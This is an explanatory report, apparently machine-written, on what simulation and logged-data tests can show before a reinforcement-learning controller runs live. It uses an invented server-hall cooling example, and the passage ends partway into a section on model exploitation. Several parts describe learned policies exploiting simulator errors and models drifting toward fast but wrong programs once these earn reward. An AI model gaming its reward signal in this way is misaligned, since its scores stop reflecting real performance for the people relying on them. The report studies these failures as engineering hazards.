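# Offline simulation and live experiment as evidence for permitting reinforcement learning with a learned controller

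## What is being permitted, and what counts as evidence

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, the result is given a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with good scores become more likely. Engineers use it to run cooling plants and to teach robots to move, and AI developers use it to train large language models. Much of the trial and error can take place in simulation, where a mistake wastes only computing time. Eventually, though, someone wants to run the program on the real system, and perhaps let it keep learning there, and someone else has to decide whether to permit it.

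The person who must answer "Can we go live?" often has little more than a simulation result to go on. The request may be to switch on a finished controller, to let a partly trained one continue training on working equipment, or to repeat in forty buildings what has so far been done in one. A simulation can be decent evidence for one of these and almost none for another.

### A server hall

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A learned controller, whose behaviour came from training rather than from rules written by an engineer, sets the cooling in a company's server hall every five minutes. The fallback is an ordinary thermostat that the operators have trusted for years and that can take over at any time. A breach is a temperature above 27 °C at any rack inlet, where cool air enters a rack of servers. Each day of operation is one trial, and a day with at least one breach is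 a failed trial.

The closest real case is described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). Its controller also acted every five minutes, on the chilled-water plants of a university and a mixed commercial building. It alternated days with the existing rule-based controller, and the team discarded the first two hours of data after each handover so that neither controller was judged on conditions the other had left. A trial in the server hall lasts a day for the same reason. The controller chooses 288 settings in a day, but heat that builds up at 14:00 is still in the room at 14:05, so the 288 readings amount to far fewer than 288 separate tests.

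The 27 °C limit is also a real one, the top of the range that ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and cooling, recommends for data centres. ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* gives that range as 17.7 to 27 °C, and the trade magazine Mission Critical explains that operators measure it at the equipment inlet. A breach in the hall reduces the safety margin but does not by itself mean that equipment is lost. In a letter to a European Commission official, ASHRAE (2025) pointed to a Facebook site at 29.4 °C and a Microsoft site at 35 °C, and allowed that a higher temperature may be acceptable after a detailed engineering study of the particular building. ENERGY STAR also estimates that each extra degree of inlet temperature can save up to 4% of cooling costs, so a controller trained to save energy will tend to run close to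 the limit.

### The loop

The reinforcement-learning loop runs once every five minutes in the hall. The controller reads an observation, made up of inlet temperatures, server load and the weather outside, and returns an action, such as a new supply-air temperature. The reward, calculated five minutes later, is the negative of the energy used in that interval, minus a large penalty for any breach. From time to time, the algorithm updates the controller using the accumulated observations, actions and rewards.

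The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written π. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set out the general form in two lines:

uₖ = π(xₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here xₖ is the state of the system at step k, uₖ is the action, wₖ is any outside disturbance (such as a heatwave or a burst of computing), and f describes the physics. The action appears in the second line, so what the controller does now affects what it reads next. Engineers call this a closed loop.

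Training usually maximizes the expected total reward over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is one step's reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If training counted only the next five minutes, a controller could score well at 14:00 by cutting the cooling and leaving the heat to be removed at 15:00.

Real controllers are larger but of the same kind. Luo and colleagues' controller took in 50 sensor values and chose 12 settings, subject to 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings. They retrained it each day on all the data collected so far.

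A controller that is still learning has to explore, because an algorithm cannot find out what a setting does unless someone tries it. On most steps, the controller of Luo and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest predicted energy use, after penalising settings whose predictions were uncertain. On a fraction of steps, it counted uncertainty in a setting's favour instead. Turning off learning can also stop this exploration. This matters a good deal for permission, because a frozen controller, whose parameters no longer change, can act differently from the same controller while it is learning, even in the same hall at the same hour.

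### Two forms of learned controller

So far, the controller has been the policy that reinforcement learning updates, but a learned controller can also be a trained component that steers another system's run.

The example here is a language-model agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the agent's *harness* as the code that wraps the model and controls how the system calls it. In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a small controller to choose the agent's next working step, such as retrieving information, checking a result, revising it or submitting the answer. They froze both the controller and the language model before use. If a developer then trained the language model by reinforcement learning on the resulting episodes, the harness controller would determine what the model trains on.

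*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built this kind of steering into training. The language model wrote ten answers to each problem. In eight of them, a small network could raise the probability of a word that would steer the reasoning, at sentence boundaries where the model was uncertain. The language model and the small network then learned from the same scores.

The difference matters to whoever gives permission, because testing a steering component alone can miss its mistakes. A cooling policy's mistakes appear in the hall, while those of a steering component appear in another model, possibly long after the component is no longer in use.

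### Three permissions

A proposer may be asking for any of the following, and each rests on its own claim.

- *Use.* The frozen controller may run the hall. Claim: on the days the hall will actually meet, this fixed policy breaches no more often than a stated rate and uses less energy than the thermostat.
- *Continued learning.* The controller may go on changing while it runs the hall. Claim: all the policies that the learner passes through, exploratory actions included, stay within stated limits, and the learner gets better and not worse.
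- *Enlargement.* The learning may cover more halls, wider settings or longer stretches without review. Claim: if either of the other claims proves false, the harm stays below a stated amount.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) draws the textbook distinction between policy evaluation, which estimates the return of a fixed policy, and policy optimisation, which searches for a better one. This distinction underlies the first two. A test can evaluate a fixed policy very well without assessing the search for a better one. If the hall's controller retrains every night for three months, about ninety policies will have run the cooling, and the simulation result applies only to the one that ran on the first day.

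Simulating the learning as well helps if the simulated learner is the one that goes live, but the two may differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Individual Atomic Control and Cooling* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts the power of a light trap holding a single atom. In simulation, the algorithm updated its network in the middle of an episode. The laboratory equipment could not do that, so live updates waited until enough new steps had accumulated over one or more episodes. A policy that lost its atom immediately would then produce almost no steps, and so no updates, and could stay bad indefinitely. The team therefore added a forced update after twelve runs without one. These changes were sensible, but they altered the learner to fix a problem that the original update schedule did not have in simulation. Such details can decide the outcome. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online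 Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three kinds of robot, which varied design choices that earlier papers tend to leave unstated, and found that some widely used defaults did harm.

Even when a live controller's savings grow, the cause can be unclear. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that the saving from a controller in Google's data centres rose from 12% to around 30% in nine months, and credited the growing supply of data. However, they measured the saving against past performance, not against a second controller running over the same months. Luo and colleagues compared their controller with the old one over the same three months and found savings of 9% and 13% at their two sites, which also grew over time. They did not attribute the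 growth to learning alone, because software fixes and autumn weather could also explain it. Their study is better evidence for using a learned controller, but it leaves partly open whether continued learning increased the savings.

Any live step relies on some version of the claim that harm is bounded. The claim matters most when the deployment is enlarged, because a larger deployment multiplies the harm from being wrong. If a controller breaches its limits on one day in a hundred, one hall will have three or four bad days a year, and forty halls will have about 146 bad hall-days between them. If all forty halls receive the same faulty update on the same night, they may well overheat on the same afternoon, a risk that no amount of experience with a single hall would have shown.

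Limits support this claim and a good average score does not, but some limits are stronger than others. Luo and colleagues could guarantee their limits on settings because the controller discarded any setting outside them. Their limits on later sensor readings held only if the prediction model was right. The 27 °C limit is of this weaker kind, because nobody can set an inlet temperature directly, only the cooling that leads to it. The hall therefore needs the thermostat as well as a cap on the settings. In *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026), the controller for a language-model agent keeps learning in operation but picks only among configurations that people have named and reviewed beforehand. This restriction limits each individual choice, but not the combined effect of repeatedly making a permitted choice at the wrong moment.

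Google took several of these steps separately. According to Gamble and Gao, the 2016 system only made recommendations, which operators vetted and carried out by hand. The 2018 system acted directly, but within a deliberately narrow range and with rules and heuristics as the backup. A wider range was promised for later.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) says that assurance should be in proportion to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system, and that it should cover a declared operational domain. A tool may need no qualification of its own if people verify every output fully and independently. The same approach can guide how much evidence each step needs in the hall. A controller whose suggestions an operator checks one by one needs far less evidence than one that acts alone at night, and a test passed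 on mild days supports permission only for mild days. EASA extended its proposed guidance to reinforcement learning only in June 2026, so there is little regulatory practice to copy yet.

### Three kinds of offline simulation

Offline simulation here means any test that does not act on the real system, and it comes in three kinds.

A physics simulator uses equations for heat, air and water to compute what happens. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) builds one for the liquid cooling of a computing centre. The simulator takes the controller's action and returns the next temperature, which the controller uses to choose its next action. The results depend on the equations and on what the modeller assumes about everything outside them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) lists simplified assumptions about load among the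 known causes of inflated results.

A learned simulator also closes the loop, but it uses a model fitted to past data instead of equations. Such a model can score well on ordinary accuracy measures and still fail to capture the effects of the controller's actions. Luo and colleagues had no good simulator and trained a model on old records to predict energy use and sensor readings. The rule-based controller in use when those records were made had kept many settings constant. The model predicted the old data well, but it often ignored the settings and predicted from the state of the plant alone. A simulator with the same fault would show the server hall at the same temperature whatever the controller did.

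The third kind replays logged data. The tester feeds recorded observations to the controller and notes what it would have done. Nothing it does can alter the next observation, because that observation is already in the log. (The word has another use. In *SimEX* (2026), a system for improving robot programs, "replay" means running the same policy again inside a simulator after each physical trial, which is a closed-loop test.)

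An open replay leaves out the effects of the new controller's own settings. For example, a log might cover a July afternoon on which the thermostat held the hottest inlet at 24 °C. At 14:00 the controller proposes less cooling than the thermostat gave. The 14:05 reading is still 24 °C, because it resulted from the thermostat's cooling, so the controller proposes less cooling again. After an hour the tester has a dozen reasonable-looking proposals and no breach. In a closed loop, where the controller's settings take effect, each setting might have warmed the inlet by 0.3 °C, bringing it to 27 °C at 14:50 and to 27.3 °C, a breach, at 14:55. Or the controller might have turned the cooling back up at 26 °C and prevented the breach. The tester cannot tell from the replay which would have happened, because the controller never received a reading of 26 °C that afternoon.

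Replay still has merits. Its inputs are real, including sensor faults and unusual days, and they contain no simulator error. Analysts can also use a log for more than listing a controller's proposals. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a different fixed policy would have scored, and offline learner simulation tries to predict how a learner would have explored and improved. Both methods need a log in which someone varied the settings. If a thermostat always applies the same cooling under the same conditions, its log contains almost no evidence of what any other setting would have done.

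## Running the offline simulation and stating what it tests

An offline simulation provides evidence only about the claim it was designed to test. The tester should therefore name the claim first, then choose a simulator that can test it and check that simulator against real records. Before running the controller, the tester should also write down what counts as a pass and what a pass would show, because almost any result can look like a pass to someone who picks the standard afterwards.

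### From a claim to a written pass

To be testable, the claim that the server hall's controller works must specify a policy, a set of conditions, a limit and a comparator. One testable claim is that version 12 of the controller, frozen, breaches the limit no more often than the thermostat and uses less energy on summer days like last year's.

The comparator needs as much care as the rest. In *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) re-tested three well-known learned controllers for computing services. One of them, an autoscaler by Rossi and colleagues, decides how many copies of a service to run. When its readings arrived ten seconds late, it beat the simple threshold rule supplied with its simulator by 965 cost units. Khilji and colleagues then replaced that rule with an equivalent of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most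 widely deployed software for running such services. The learned controller's advantage shrank to 23 units, and with no delay the standard autoscaler had a cost about 32 units lower. Most of the 965-unit advantage arose because the threshold rule, given late readings, swung between its smallest and largest number of copies. In the hall, the right comparator is the thermostat as the operators actually run it, including their years of tuning.

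The choice of simulator also depends on the claim being tested. Testing a claim about temperature requires a closed loop, which rules out replay. To test whether the controller sends sensible settings when a sensor fails, a replay of real faults may be better than a physics model that contains none. Testing a claim about learning requires a simulator that also runs the update algorithm, on the schedule it will follow in the hall.

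The tester then checks the simulator against records that the modeller did not use. For the hall, the tester feeds in last summer's weather, server load and thermostat settings, and compares the simulated temperatures with the recorded ones. The most informative days are those on which operators changed the settings, because, as Luo and colleagues found, a model can predict ordinary days well even if its predictions don't depend on the settings at all. Hot afternoons need a separate check. Suppose the simulator is usually within 0.3 °C of the record but has been as much as 0.8 °C too low on the hottest days. A simulated maximum of 26.5 °C would then not count as a pass, because the real inlet could have reached 27.3 °C.

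Such a check can reveal large errors even in data that look reliable. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained language models to write fast programs and scored each program against stored running times of human solutions. They reran the human solutions to 33 problems, about 20 times each, to see whether the stored times still held. Rankings based on the stored times had a correlation of only 0.54 with rankings based on the new ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Multiplying each stored time by 0.63 and adding 53 milliseconds raised the correlation to 0.96. They tested this correction on one problem at a time, fitting it on the other 32. When they repeated the exercise later, the multiplier had barely changed, but the added constant had fallen to 38 milliseconds, a large enough change to matter for the fastest programs. A hall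 also changes as servers are added or removed and filters clog, so a check made a year ago may no longer apply to the current simulation.

Both controllers should face the same simulated days, so that a mild week does not make one of them look better. Khilji and colleagues compared controllers on 30 matched workloads and wrote down their predictions, statistical tests and rejection rules before they added any delay or disturbance. They also varied the severity of each disturbance. Decima, a learned scheduler for data-processing jobs, finished jobs sooner than a fixed division of the machines at almost every delay they tried, but at a quarter of the main delay setting the fixed division did better in 24 of 30 matched runs. Simulating one heatwave at one strength could likewise miss the conditions in which a learned controller does worse.

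For the hall, the written statement might read:

> A pass means that the frozen version 12 kept every simulated inlet below 26.2 °C on all 92 days from June to August and used less energy than the thermostat on the same days. The limit is 26.2 °C because the simulator's temperatures have been up to 0.8 °C too low. The run includes no sensor faults, no outside temperatures above 35 °C and no learning.

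The last sentence is probably the most useful to the person who must decide, and two further cautions should accompany it. The 92 simulated days do not count as 92 live trials, even if an analyst later combines simulated and live results. If the controller was trained in the same simulator, it may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

### Scoring a fixed policy from old data

Off-policy evaluation needs only a log of varied settings that includes the probability of each choice, not a simulator of the hall. Suppose that on 100 hot afternoons the operators chose at random between normal cooling, with probability 0.8, and reduced cooling, with probability 0.2, and that five breaches occurred. Off-policy evaluation would use this log to estimate how often a new policy would breach if it chose reduced cooling with probability 0.6.

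The log contains too few afternoons of reduced cooling to stand in for the new policy, so importance weighting makes each of them count for more. The weight of an afternoon is the new policy's probability of making the recorded choice, divided by the probability with which the operators made it:

weight = π(a | x) / b(a | x)

Here x is the situation, a is the recorded action, π is the new policy and b is the policy that produced the log.

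| Cooling | Afternoons | Breaches | Probability in the log | Probability under the new policy | Weight | Weighted breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reduced | 20 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | 9 |

The weighted breaches add up to 10 in 100 afternoons. This gives an estimated breach rate for the new policy, without running it, of 10%, twice the rate in the log.

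But the estimate depends heavily on a few afternoons. Three afternoons account for nine of the ten weighted breaches, and one more breach under reduced cooling would have raised the estimate to 13%. If the operators had tried reduced cooling with a probability of only 0.02, each afternoon with reduced cooling would carry a weight of 30, and a single breach would add 30 percentage points.

Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, rely mainly on a "doubly robust" estimate, which starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct it. Suppose a model predicts a breach on 3% of afternoons with normal cooling and 12% with reduced cooling. Its prediction for the new policy is then 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 12% = 8.4%. Per 100 afternoons, the log contains 0.4 fewer breaches than predicted under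 normal cooling and 0.6 more under reduced cooling. Weighted by 0.5 and 3, these differences add 1.6 breaches, which brings the estimate back to 10%. The two methods agree exactly here because the example is tidy. In a messier log, the doubly robust estimate is often steadier, and with enough data it approaches the truth if either the model or the recorded probabilities are correct.

So far, each afternoon has involved one choice. The hall controller makes 288 choices a day, so a day's weight is the product of 288 ratios. If the new policy were 1.1 times as likely as the old one to make each recorded choice, that day's weight would be about 800 billion. If it were 0.9 times as likely, the weight would be practically zero. A few days with very large weights can therefore determine the whole estimate, even when the two policies differ only slightly at each step.

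A controller that keeps learning raises a different problem, which more data of the same kind would not solve. The formula requires a policy π that the analyst can write down in advance. Suppose the controller starts with a 0.6 probability of reduced cooling, then drops to 0.3 after a breach or rises to 0.8 after a quiet afternoon. From the log, the analyst can estimate breach rates of 10%, 6.25% and 12.5% for these three probabilities, each held fixed. The log does not directly give the learner's breach rate, because that depends on how often the learner uses each setting, which depends on earlier breaches. After ninety nights of updates there are far too many possible histories to list. Alves and colleagues make the same point about their own estimates. They score a stationary rule, but the algorithms they would deploy change with experience, so they use the scores to compare candidates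 and do not promise an exact ranking.

### What freezing can hide

Whether the controller is frozen or keeps learning can decide the result of a simulation. The Rossi autoscaler is a simple learner that keeps updating a table of values as it runs. Before disturbing it, Khilji and colleagues checked that they could reproduce its published results to within 15%, a tolerance they fixed in advance. With learning switched on, all six figures came within 0.4% of the published ones. When they froze the controller, its cost nearly tripled, from 204.1 to 608.9, and it failed the check.

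Freezing the autoscaler's learning also reversed how it compared with the threshold rule when readings arrived late. The learning version cost 965.1 units less than the threshold rule, while the frozen version cost 233.7 units more. An assessor can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same controller depending on whether its learning is left on. The result does not show that the autoscaler would do well in service, because both versions ran in a simulator and the threshold rule was a weak comparator.

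A frozen test can err in either direction, so it is not simply a cautious version of a live one, even though a controller that cannot change cannot get worse. The frozen test made this autoscaler look far worse than it was. Such a test could as easily make a controller look too good, since one that behaves well while frozen may start to breach once it explores.

### Simulating the learner from logged data

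In *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Frujeri and colleagues (2022) aim to simulate the learning itself. They treat a learner as a rule that turns a history of observations, actions and rewards into a policy. In offline learner simulation, the tester feeds the learner a history built from logged data, and the learner updates itself as it goes. The aim is for such histories to have the same distribution as those the learner would have met on the real system.

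Their method builds on per-state rejection sampling, which Mandel and colleagues published in 2016. It works as follows.

1. Sort the log by starting state, so that each state has its own queue of records, and shuffle every queue. A record holds the action, the reward, the next state and the probabilities that the logging policy gave to each action.
2. Compute the learner's current policy from the history it has received so far.
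3. Draw a record from the queue for the current state.
4. For each possible action, divide the learner's probability by the logging policy's, and call the largest of these ratios M. Accept the record with a probability equal to the ratio for its own action divided by M.
5. After a rejection, discard the record and draw another. After an acceptance, add the record to the learner's history and move to the queue for the next state.
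6. Stop when the queue for the current state is empty.

As an example of step 4, suppose 100 records in the cooling log start from the state "hot afternoon", 80 with normal cooling and 20 with reduced cooling, and the learner currently gives reduced cooling a probability of 0.6. The ratios are 0.5 for normal cooling and 3 for reduced cooling, so M is 3. The method accepts every record of reduced cooling and one in six records of normal cooling. If the learner's policy stayed the same throughout, this would leave 20 afternoons of reduced cooling and about 13 of normal cooling, the same 60:40 mix that the learner would have produced by picking each action itself.

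The drawback is that the method discards two thirds of the records before the learner can use them. The further the learner moves from the old policy, the faster it uses up the log. If it later raises its probability of reduced cooling to 0.9, for example, the method will accept only about 22 records in 100.

The method considers each record only once, which keeps the simulation unbiased but guarantees that a long enough run will exhaust some queue. In the hall, that would probably be the queue for a state that a cautious thermostat rarely produces, such as 26 °C with reduced cooling. The run then ends because there is no more evidence about what would have happened next. The tester could extend it by accepting records that do not match or by filling the gap with a fitted model, but the extra steps would be partly invented.

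Tang and colleagues therefore judge a simulation by two measures. Efficiency is how long it runs before it stops. Fidelity is how closely it follows the real learner, measured here as the error between the simulated and real learning curves. Measuring fidelity requires the real curve, which the team can get in an experiment by running the learner. The hall's operators need permission before they can run the learner and get that curve, so they have to rely on fidelity measured elsewhere.

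The experiments used a grid of 25 cells, in which an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. It loses 0.1 for each step and gains 1 at the goal. In the harder version, the agent observed its exact coordinates within a cell, so almost no two observations were the same. Sorting the log by observation would have left a single record in almost every queue, so the team trained an encoder, a small neural network, to group observations that appear to lead to, and follow from, the same things, and sorted the log by group. The log held a million steps of a random walk, and the learner used PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, for up to 50 epochs of 5,000 steps.

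| How the simulation chose records | Median length in epochs | Error against the real learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| True cell, with the action check of step 4 | 17 | 0.173 |
| Encoder's group, with the action check | 16 | 0.203 |
| Matching state, no action check | 50 | 1.148 |
| Action check, any state | 50 | 1.221 |
| At random | 50 | 1.514 |

The encoder did almost as well as perfect knowledge of the cells. The three looser methods ran to the full 50 epochs because they accepted records that did not fit, and their errors were more than five times as large. Tang and colleagues point out that errors are strictly comparable only over the same length of training, so this ratio is rough. Even the good simulation accepted only about 80,000 of the million steps in its log. The random walk had spent most of its time near the start, while an improving learner heads for the goal, where records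 are scarcer.

An error of 0.2 is small, but it measures only the match between learning curves, which are averages. Tang and colleagues warn that a close match on such a summary is necessary but is not enough to show that a simulation is faithful. For example, their encoder had grouped some distant cells together, including the starting cell and one three places to its right. When the team replayed the same actions in the simulation and in the real grid, the simulated agent often jumped from the start to the lower right, a move the real grid does not allow, even though the learning curves were close.

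This is a serious limitation for claims about the path. A simulation of the hall could predict the average energy saving correctly even if its simulated air temperature jumped from 24 °C to 26.5 °C between readings, or if it never passed through a state that leads to a breach. A matching average is little evidence about the worst afternoon, which permission for continued learning also has to cover.

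Another experiment in the same paper resembles the hall even more closely. The team added a counter to each observation to stand in for something like the time of day. It advanced by one at every step and restarted after 32. Sorting the log by cell alone scrambled the counter, so that a simulated step could go from 1 to 20, and the learning curve no longer matched. In a cooling log, the same mistake could put 3 a.m. directly after 2 p.m., with a corresponding jump in the weather. The team fixed the simulation by keeping a separate queue for the counter, but they assumed they knew which part of each observation the agent could influence. In the hall, the controller can't influence the time or the weather, but it may influence server load if operators move work around when the room gets warm.

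These results make offline learner simulation a promising way to find out what a log's data can support, although the evidence comes from a very small environment. A run that stops early is also useful, because it identifies a state where the operators need more data before they run a learner live.

### Screening candidates before a live run

An offline test can also serve the more modest purpose of shortening the list of algorithms or settings worth an expensive live run. A wrong answer then does less harm than it would in a decision to go live, as long as nobody treats being on the list as permission to go live.

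Alves and colleagues used off-policy evaluation in this way to ask whether the log of a finished A/B test could show that an adaptive experiment would be worthwhile. An ordinary A/B test assigns people to options with fixed probabilities, while an adaptive experiment shifts the probabilities as results come in, so that people increasingly get the option that seems to suit people like them. The team generated logs of 3,000 observations and used doubly robust estimates to compare four adaptive algorithms against fixed rules. They then ran the same policies in a simulator 100 times, for 500 steps each time.

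The adaptive algorithms earned at least 30% more than any fixed rule when people responded differently to the options. When everyone responded alike, always giving the better option did as well as the best algorithm. The offline estimates correctly identified both situations, but the authors do not trust them for ranking good adaptive algorithms against each other.

This was an easy test because the simulator used exactly the response probabilities that had produced the logs, so nothing had drifted and no group of people was missing. The team also tried real data, where the estimates favoured adaptive rules for a large advertising dataset and showed no clear advantage for an email campaign, but they did not follow up either result with a live experiment. Their method also assumes that each choice has no effect on later ones, which holds for emails to different customers but not for successive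 cooling settings. In the hall, the method might help to screen a single daily choice, such as the morning's starting temperature, if little heat carries over from the day before. It would not suit the five-minute controller without considerable extra work.

Chambon and colleagues had to choose among many ways of scoring programs, and each live training run used 8 to 32 GPU nodes for hours or days. A program had to be correct, but speed could also affect the score through the choice of tests, time limits, or a ranking against human solutions, each with thresholds to set. The team built an offline simulator that kept the scoring rules unchanged but replaced the two compute-heavy parts of the loop. It used stored human solutions instead of the model's output, and corrected running times instead of fresh execution.

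The simulator worked through the human solutions from slow to fast and recorded how many passed under each set of rules. A useful set should fail most slow programs and pass most fast ones, with the pass rate rising gradually in between. If nearly everything passes, faster code earns little extra reward, and if nearly everything fails, the model seldom gets a reward to learn from. The simulation therefore shows how the scoring rules respond to better programs. It contains no learner, so it cannot show whether a model given those rewards would write better programs. Tang and colleagues' method includes a learner and logged consequences, whereas this simulation only scores programs.

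The team used the simulation mostly to choose thresholds within each type of scoring. In the ranking version, for example, it suggested that requiring answers to be in the fastest 10% was too strict and that accepting the fastest 90% was too lenient. The team then compared the simulation's measures with the results of 20 live training runs on a model with 7 billion parameters. The outcome was the share of answers that were both correct and among the fastest 30% of human solutions. Settings whose pass rate rose most evenly with program quality tended to do best, with a correlation of magnitude 0.83. Noise in the simulated curve made no difference. For correctness alone, none of the simulation's measures predicted the live result with statistical significance.

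The live runs partly confirmed the simulator's screening. One setting chosen for live training, which required a program to rank in the top 30%, raised the share of answers that were correct and in the faster half from 18.0% under standard training to 31.3%. The paper describes the simulator as good at removing hopeless settings, but states that it remains unclear whether it can rank the rest. The 20 runs also provide little evidence of how many good settings the screening rejected, because the team chose which settings to train live partly on the basis of the simulator's results.

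Some settings that reached live training did badly. One group set the time limit for each test from the running times of human solutions. After 5,000 training steps, the models trained this way gave correct answers 31 to 36% of the time, compared with 41 to 43% for two comparison runs, and the team stopped training them early. Too often, all of a model's attempts at a problem received the same score, which left the algorithm nothing to learn from. How often this happens depends on what the model can write at that stage of training, which can't be determined from human solutions.

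The team met a related problem when they changed how the score combined speed with correctness. Under the ranking version, 46.2% of answers were correct when only correct programs got credit for speed. The figure fell to 35.8% when the team averaged the two scores, which gave fast but wrong programs some reward. Testing on a fixed set of human solutions cannot measure how far a model will drift towards fast, wrong programs once they earn a reward.

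## Why a controller can pass in simulation and fail when it learns live

Engineers check a simulator of the server hall against temperatures and settings that the thermostat produced. A learning controller soon produces different ones, so it can pass in simulation because of predictions that nobody has compared with the real hall. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it changes the controller in whatever way raises the score, even where the score is wrong.

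### Small errors that add up

A result known as the simulation lemma limits how far a slightly wrong simulator can misjudge a fixed policy. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trace it to a series of papers that began in 1999. One common form is:

value error ≤ reward error / (1 − γ) + γ × transition error × maximum reward / (1 − γ)²

The value of a policy is its expected total reward, discounted by γ as before. The value error is the difference between the policy's value in the simulator and its value on the real system. The reward error is the simulator's largest error in the reward for one step, where rewards range from 0 to the maximum. The transition error is its largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. If the transition error is 0.01, the probability that the hottest inlet passes 26 °C at the next step differs by at most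 one percentage point between the simulator and the hall.

The last term contains a square because a transition error can occur at any step and affect all the reward after it. At each step there is a small chance, no larger than the transition error, that the simulation and the real system move to different states. All the remaining reward may then be wrong, by at most the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ. Adding up this possible error over all steps, with their discounts, divides by 1 − γ a second time.

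If γ = 0.99, the maximum reward is 1 and there is no reward error, the largest possible value is 100. A transition error of 0.001 allows a value error of 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01² = 9.9, so a policy with a simulated value of 80 could have a true value between about 70 and 90. A transition error of 0.01 allows a value error of 99, so the same policy could have any possible value.

Wagenmaker and colleagues use a version of the bound for runs of a fixed length. For a run of H steps, each with a reward of at most 1, the simulator's best policy falls short of the best real policy by at most 2H² times the transition error. A day in the hall has 288 steps, so the bound becomes useless once the transition error reaches 1/576, or about 0.0017.

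The lemma covers the worst case, and real errors often do less damage. Some cancel out, and a cooling system that responds to heat will correct part of a temperature error. A large bound therefore means only that good five-minute predictions are not enough to support a claim about a whole day. It is not evidence that a controller will fail.

For a policy that never changes, the transition error only has to be small on average over the situations the policy reaches, and a tester can at least examine those. Learning can change which situations the policy reaches. Suppose the hall simulator's transition error is 0.001 in ordinary conditions but 0.05 when cooling is low and the hottest inlet is above 26 °C, because the log contains few such afternoons. A controller that spends 1% of its time in those warm conditions has an average error of about 0.0015, which gives a bound of about 15. If it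 then learns that running warm saves energy and comes to spend 30% of its time there, the average error rises to about 0.016 even though the simulator has not changed, and the bound rises to about 155, which is more than the largest possible value.

A learned simulator can pass a one-step accuracy test and still predict poorly over the longer runs used to train a policy. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) measured how errors build up in a published learned simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. One experiment removed the smallest 30% of the weights from rebuilt copies of the simulator's network. Singh defined skill as a simulator's advantage over a forecast that nothing will change. The altered copies kept 90% of their skill one step ahead, but only 39% at 100 steps (two seconds), the length of the simulator's runs during policy training. By 368 steps,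 they were worse than the forecast of no change.

The best remedy for this build-up is to train and check the simulator on long runs in which its own predictions become its next inputs. Singh compared one-step training with training on the simulator's own eight-step runs, holding out each of ten recorded episodes in turn. The eight-step training gave smaller errors at 368 steps on all ten episodes, although one-step training did better one step ahead. For the hall, this means comparing whole simulated days with the record. That comparison does not show how accurate the simulator is under settings missing from the record, because even a long run of this kind uses commands that some earlier controller chose.

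### Picking the best of many

A simulator can mislead a team even if its errors average zero. Suppose the team trains 100 controllers that would all do equally well in the hall. The simulator scores each one out of 100, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. The team proposes the controller with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the team should expect the simulator to have overrated this controller by about 12.5 points.

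Most of this effect comes from the first few comparisons. The expected overrating is already 7.7 points with ten candidates and rises to only 16.2 with a thousand. The hall's controller is version 12. If the team chose it as the best-scoring of twelve equally good versions, its score is probably about eight points too high, even though the team did not cheat.

Real candidates usually differ in quality, which reduces the problem. If their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 5, the winner's estimated value is about 17.7 points above the average, half of it real and half error. An error shared by every controller may leave the ranking unchanged, but it still inflates the winner's estimated value.

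Whoever decides should ask how many candidates there were, including abandoned reward formulas, repeated runs with different random numbers, and copies saved at different points in training. The team can correct for having picked the best by scoring the winner again on a test whose errors are independent of the first test's, where its expected overrating is zero. New weather in the same simulator does not make the errors fully independent. If the simulator underestimates the heat around one rack and the winning controller saves energy by cooling that rack too little, it will win on the new days too. A second simulator, built by other people from other data, is a better test, but both simulators may leave out the same blocked vent. If the team scores all 100 controllers on the second simulator and picks the best again, the choice will again favor controllers whose scores are too high.

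Reinforcement learning selects for high simulator scores much more strongly than a team choosing among finished controllers does, because each update shifts the controller towards whatever scores higher in the simulator. In a pilot, Singh trained policies in three rebuilt versions of the robot simulator and in the originally released version. The imagined returns (total rewards inside the simulator) were 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 for the rebuilt versions and 2.07 for the released one. In a separate physics model, the three policies from the rebuilt versions fell in every episode, while the policy from the released version fell in 10%. The returns aren't directly comparable because they came from different simulators, but a developer with no other evidence might well have preferred the three policies that fell every time.

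### A recording without a single fall

Model exploitation occurs when a controller learns behaviour that scores well only because of errors in the simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) explains why good average accuracy does not prevent it. A simulator can be right about 99% of transitions and badly wrong about one, and training can produce a policy that visits that transition repeatedly.

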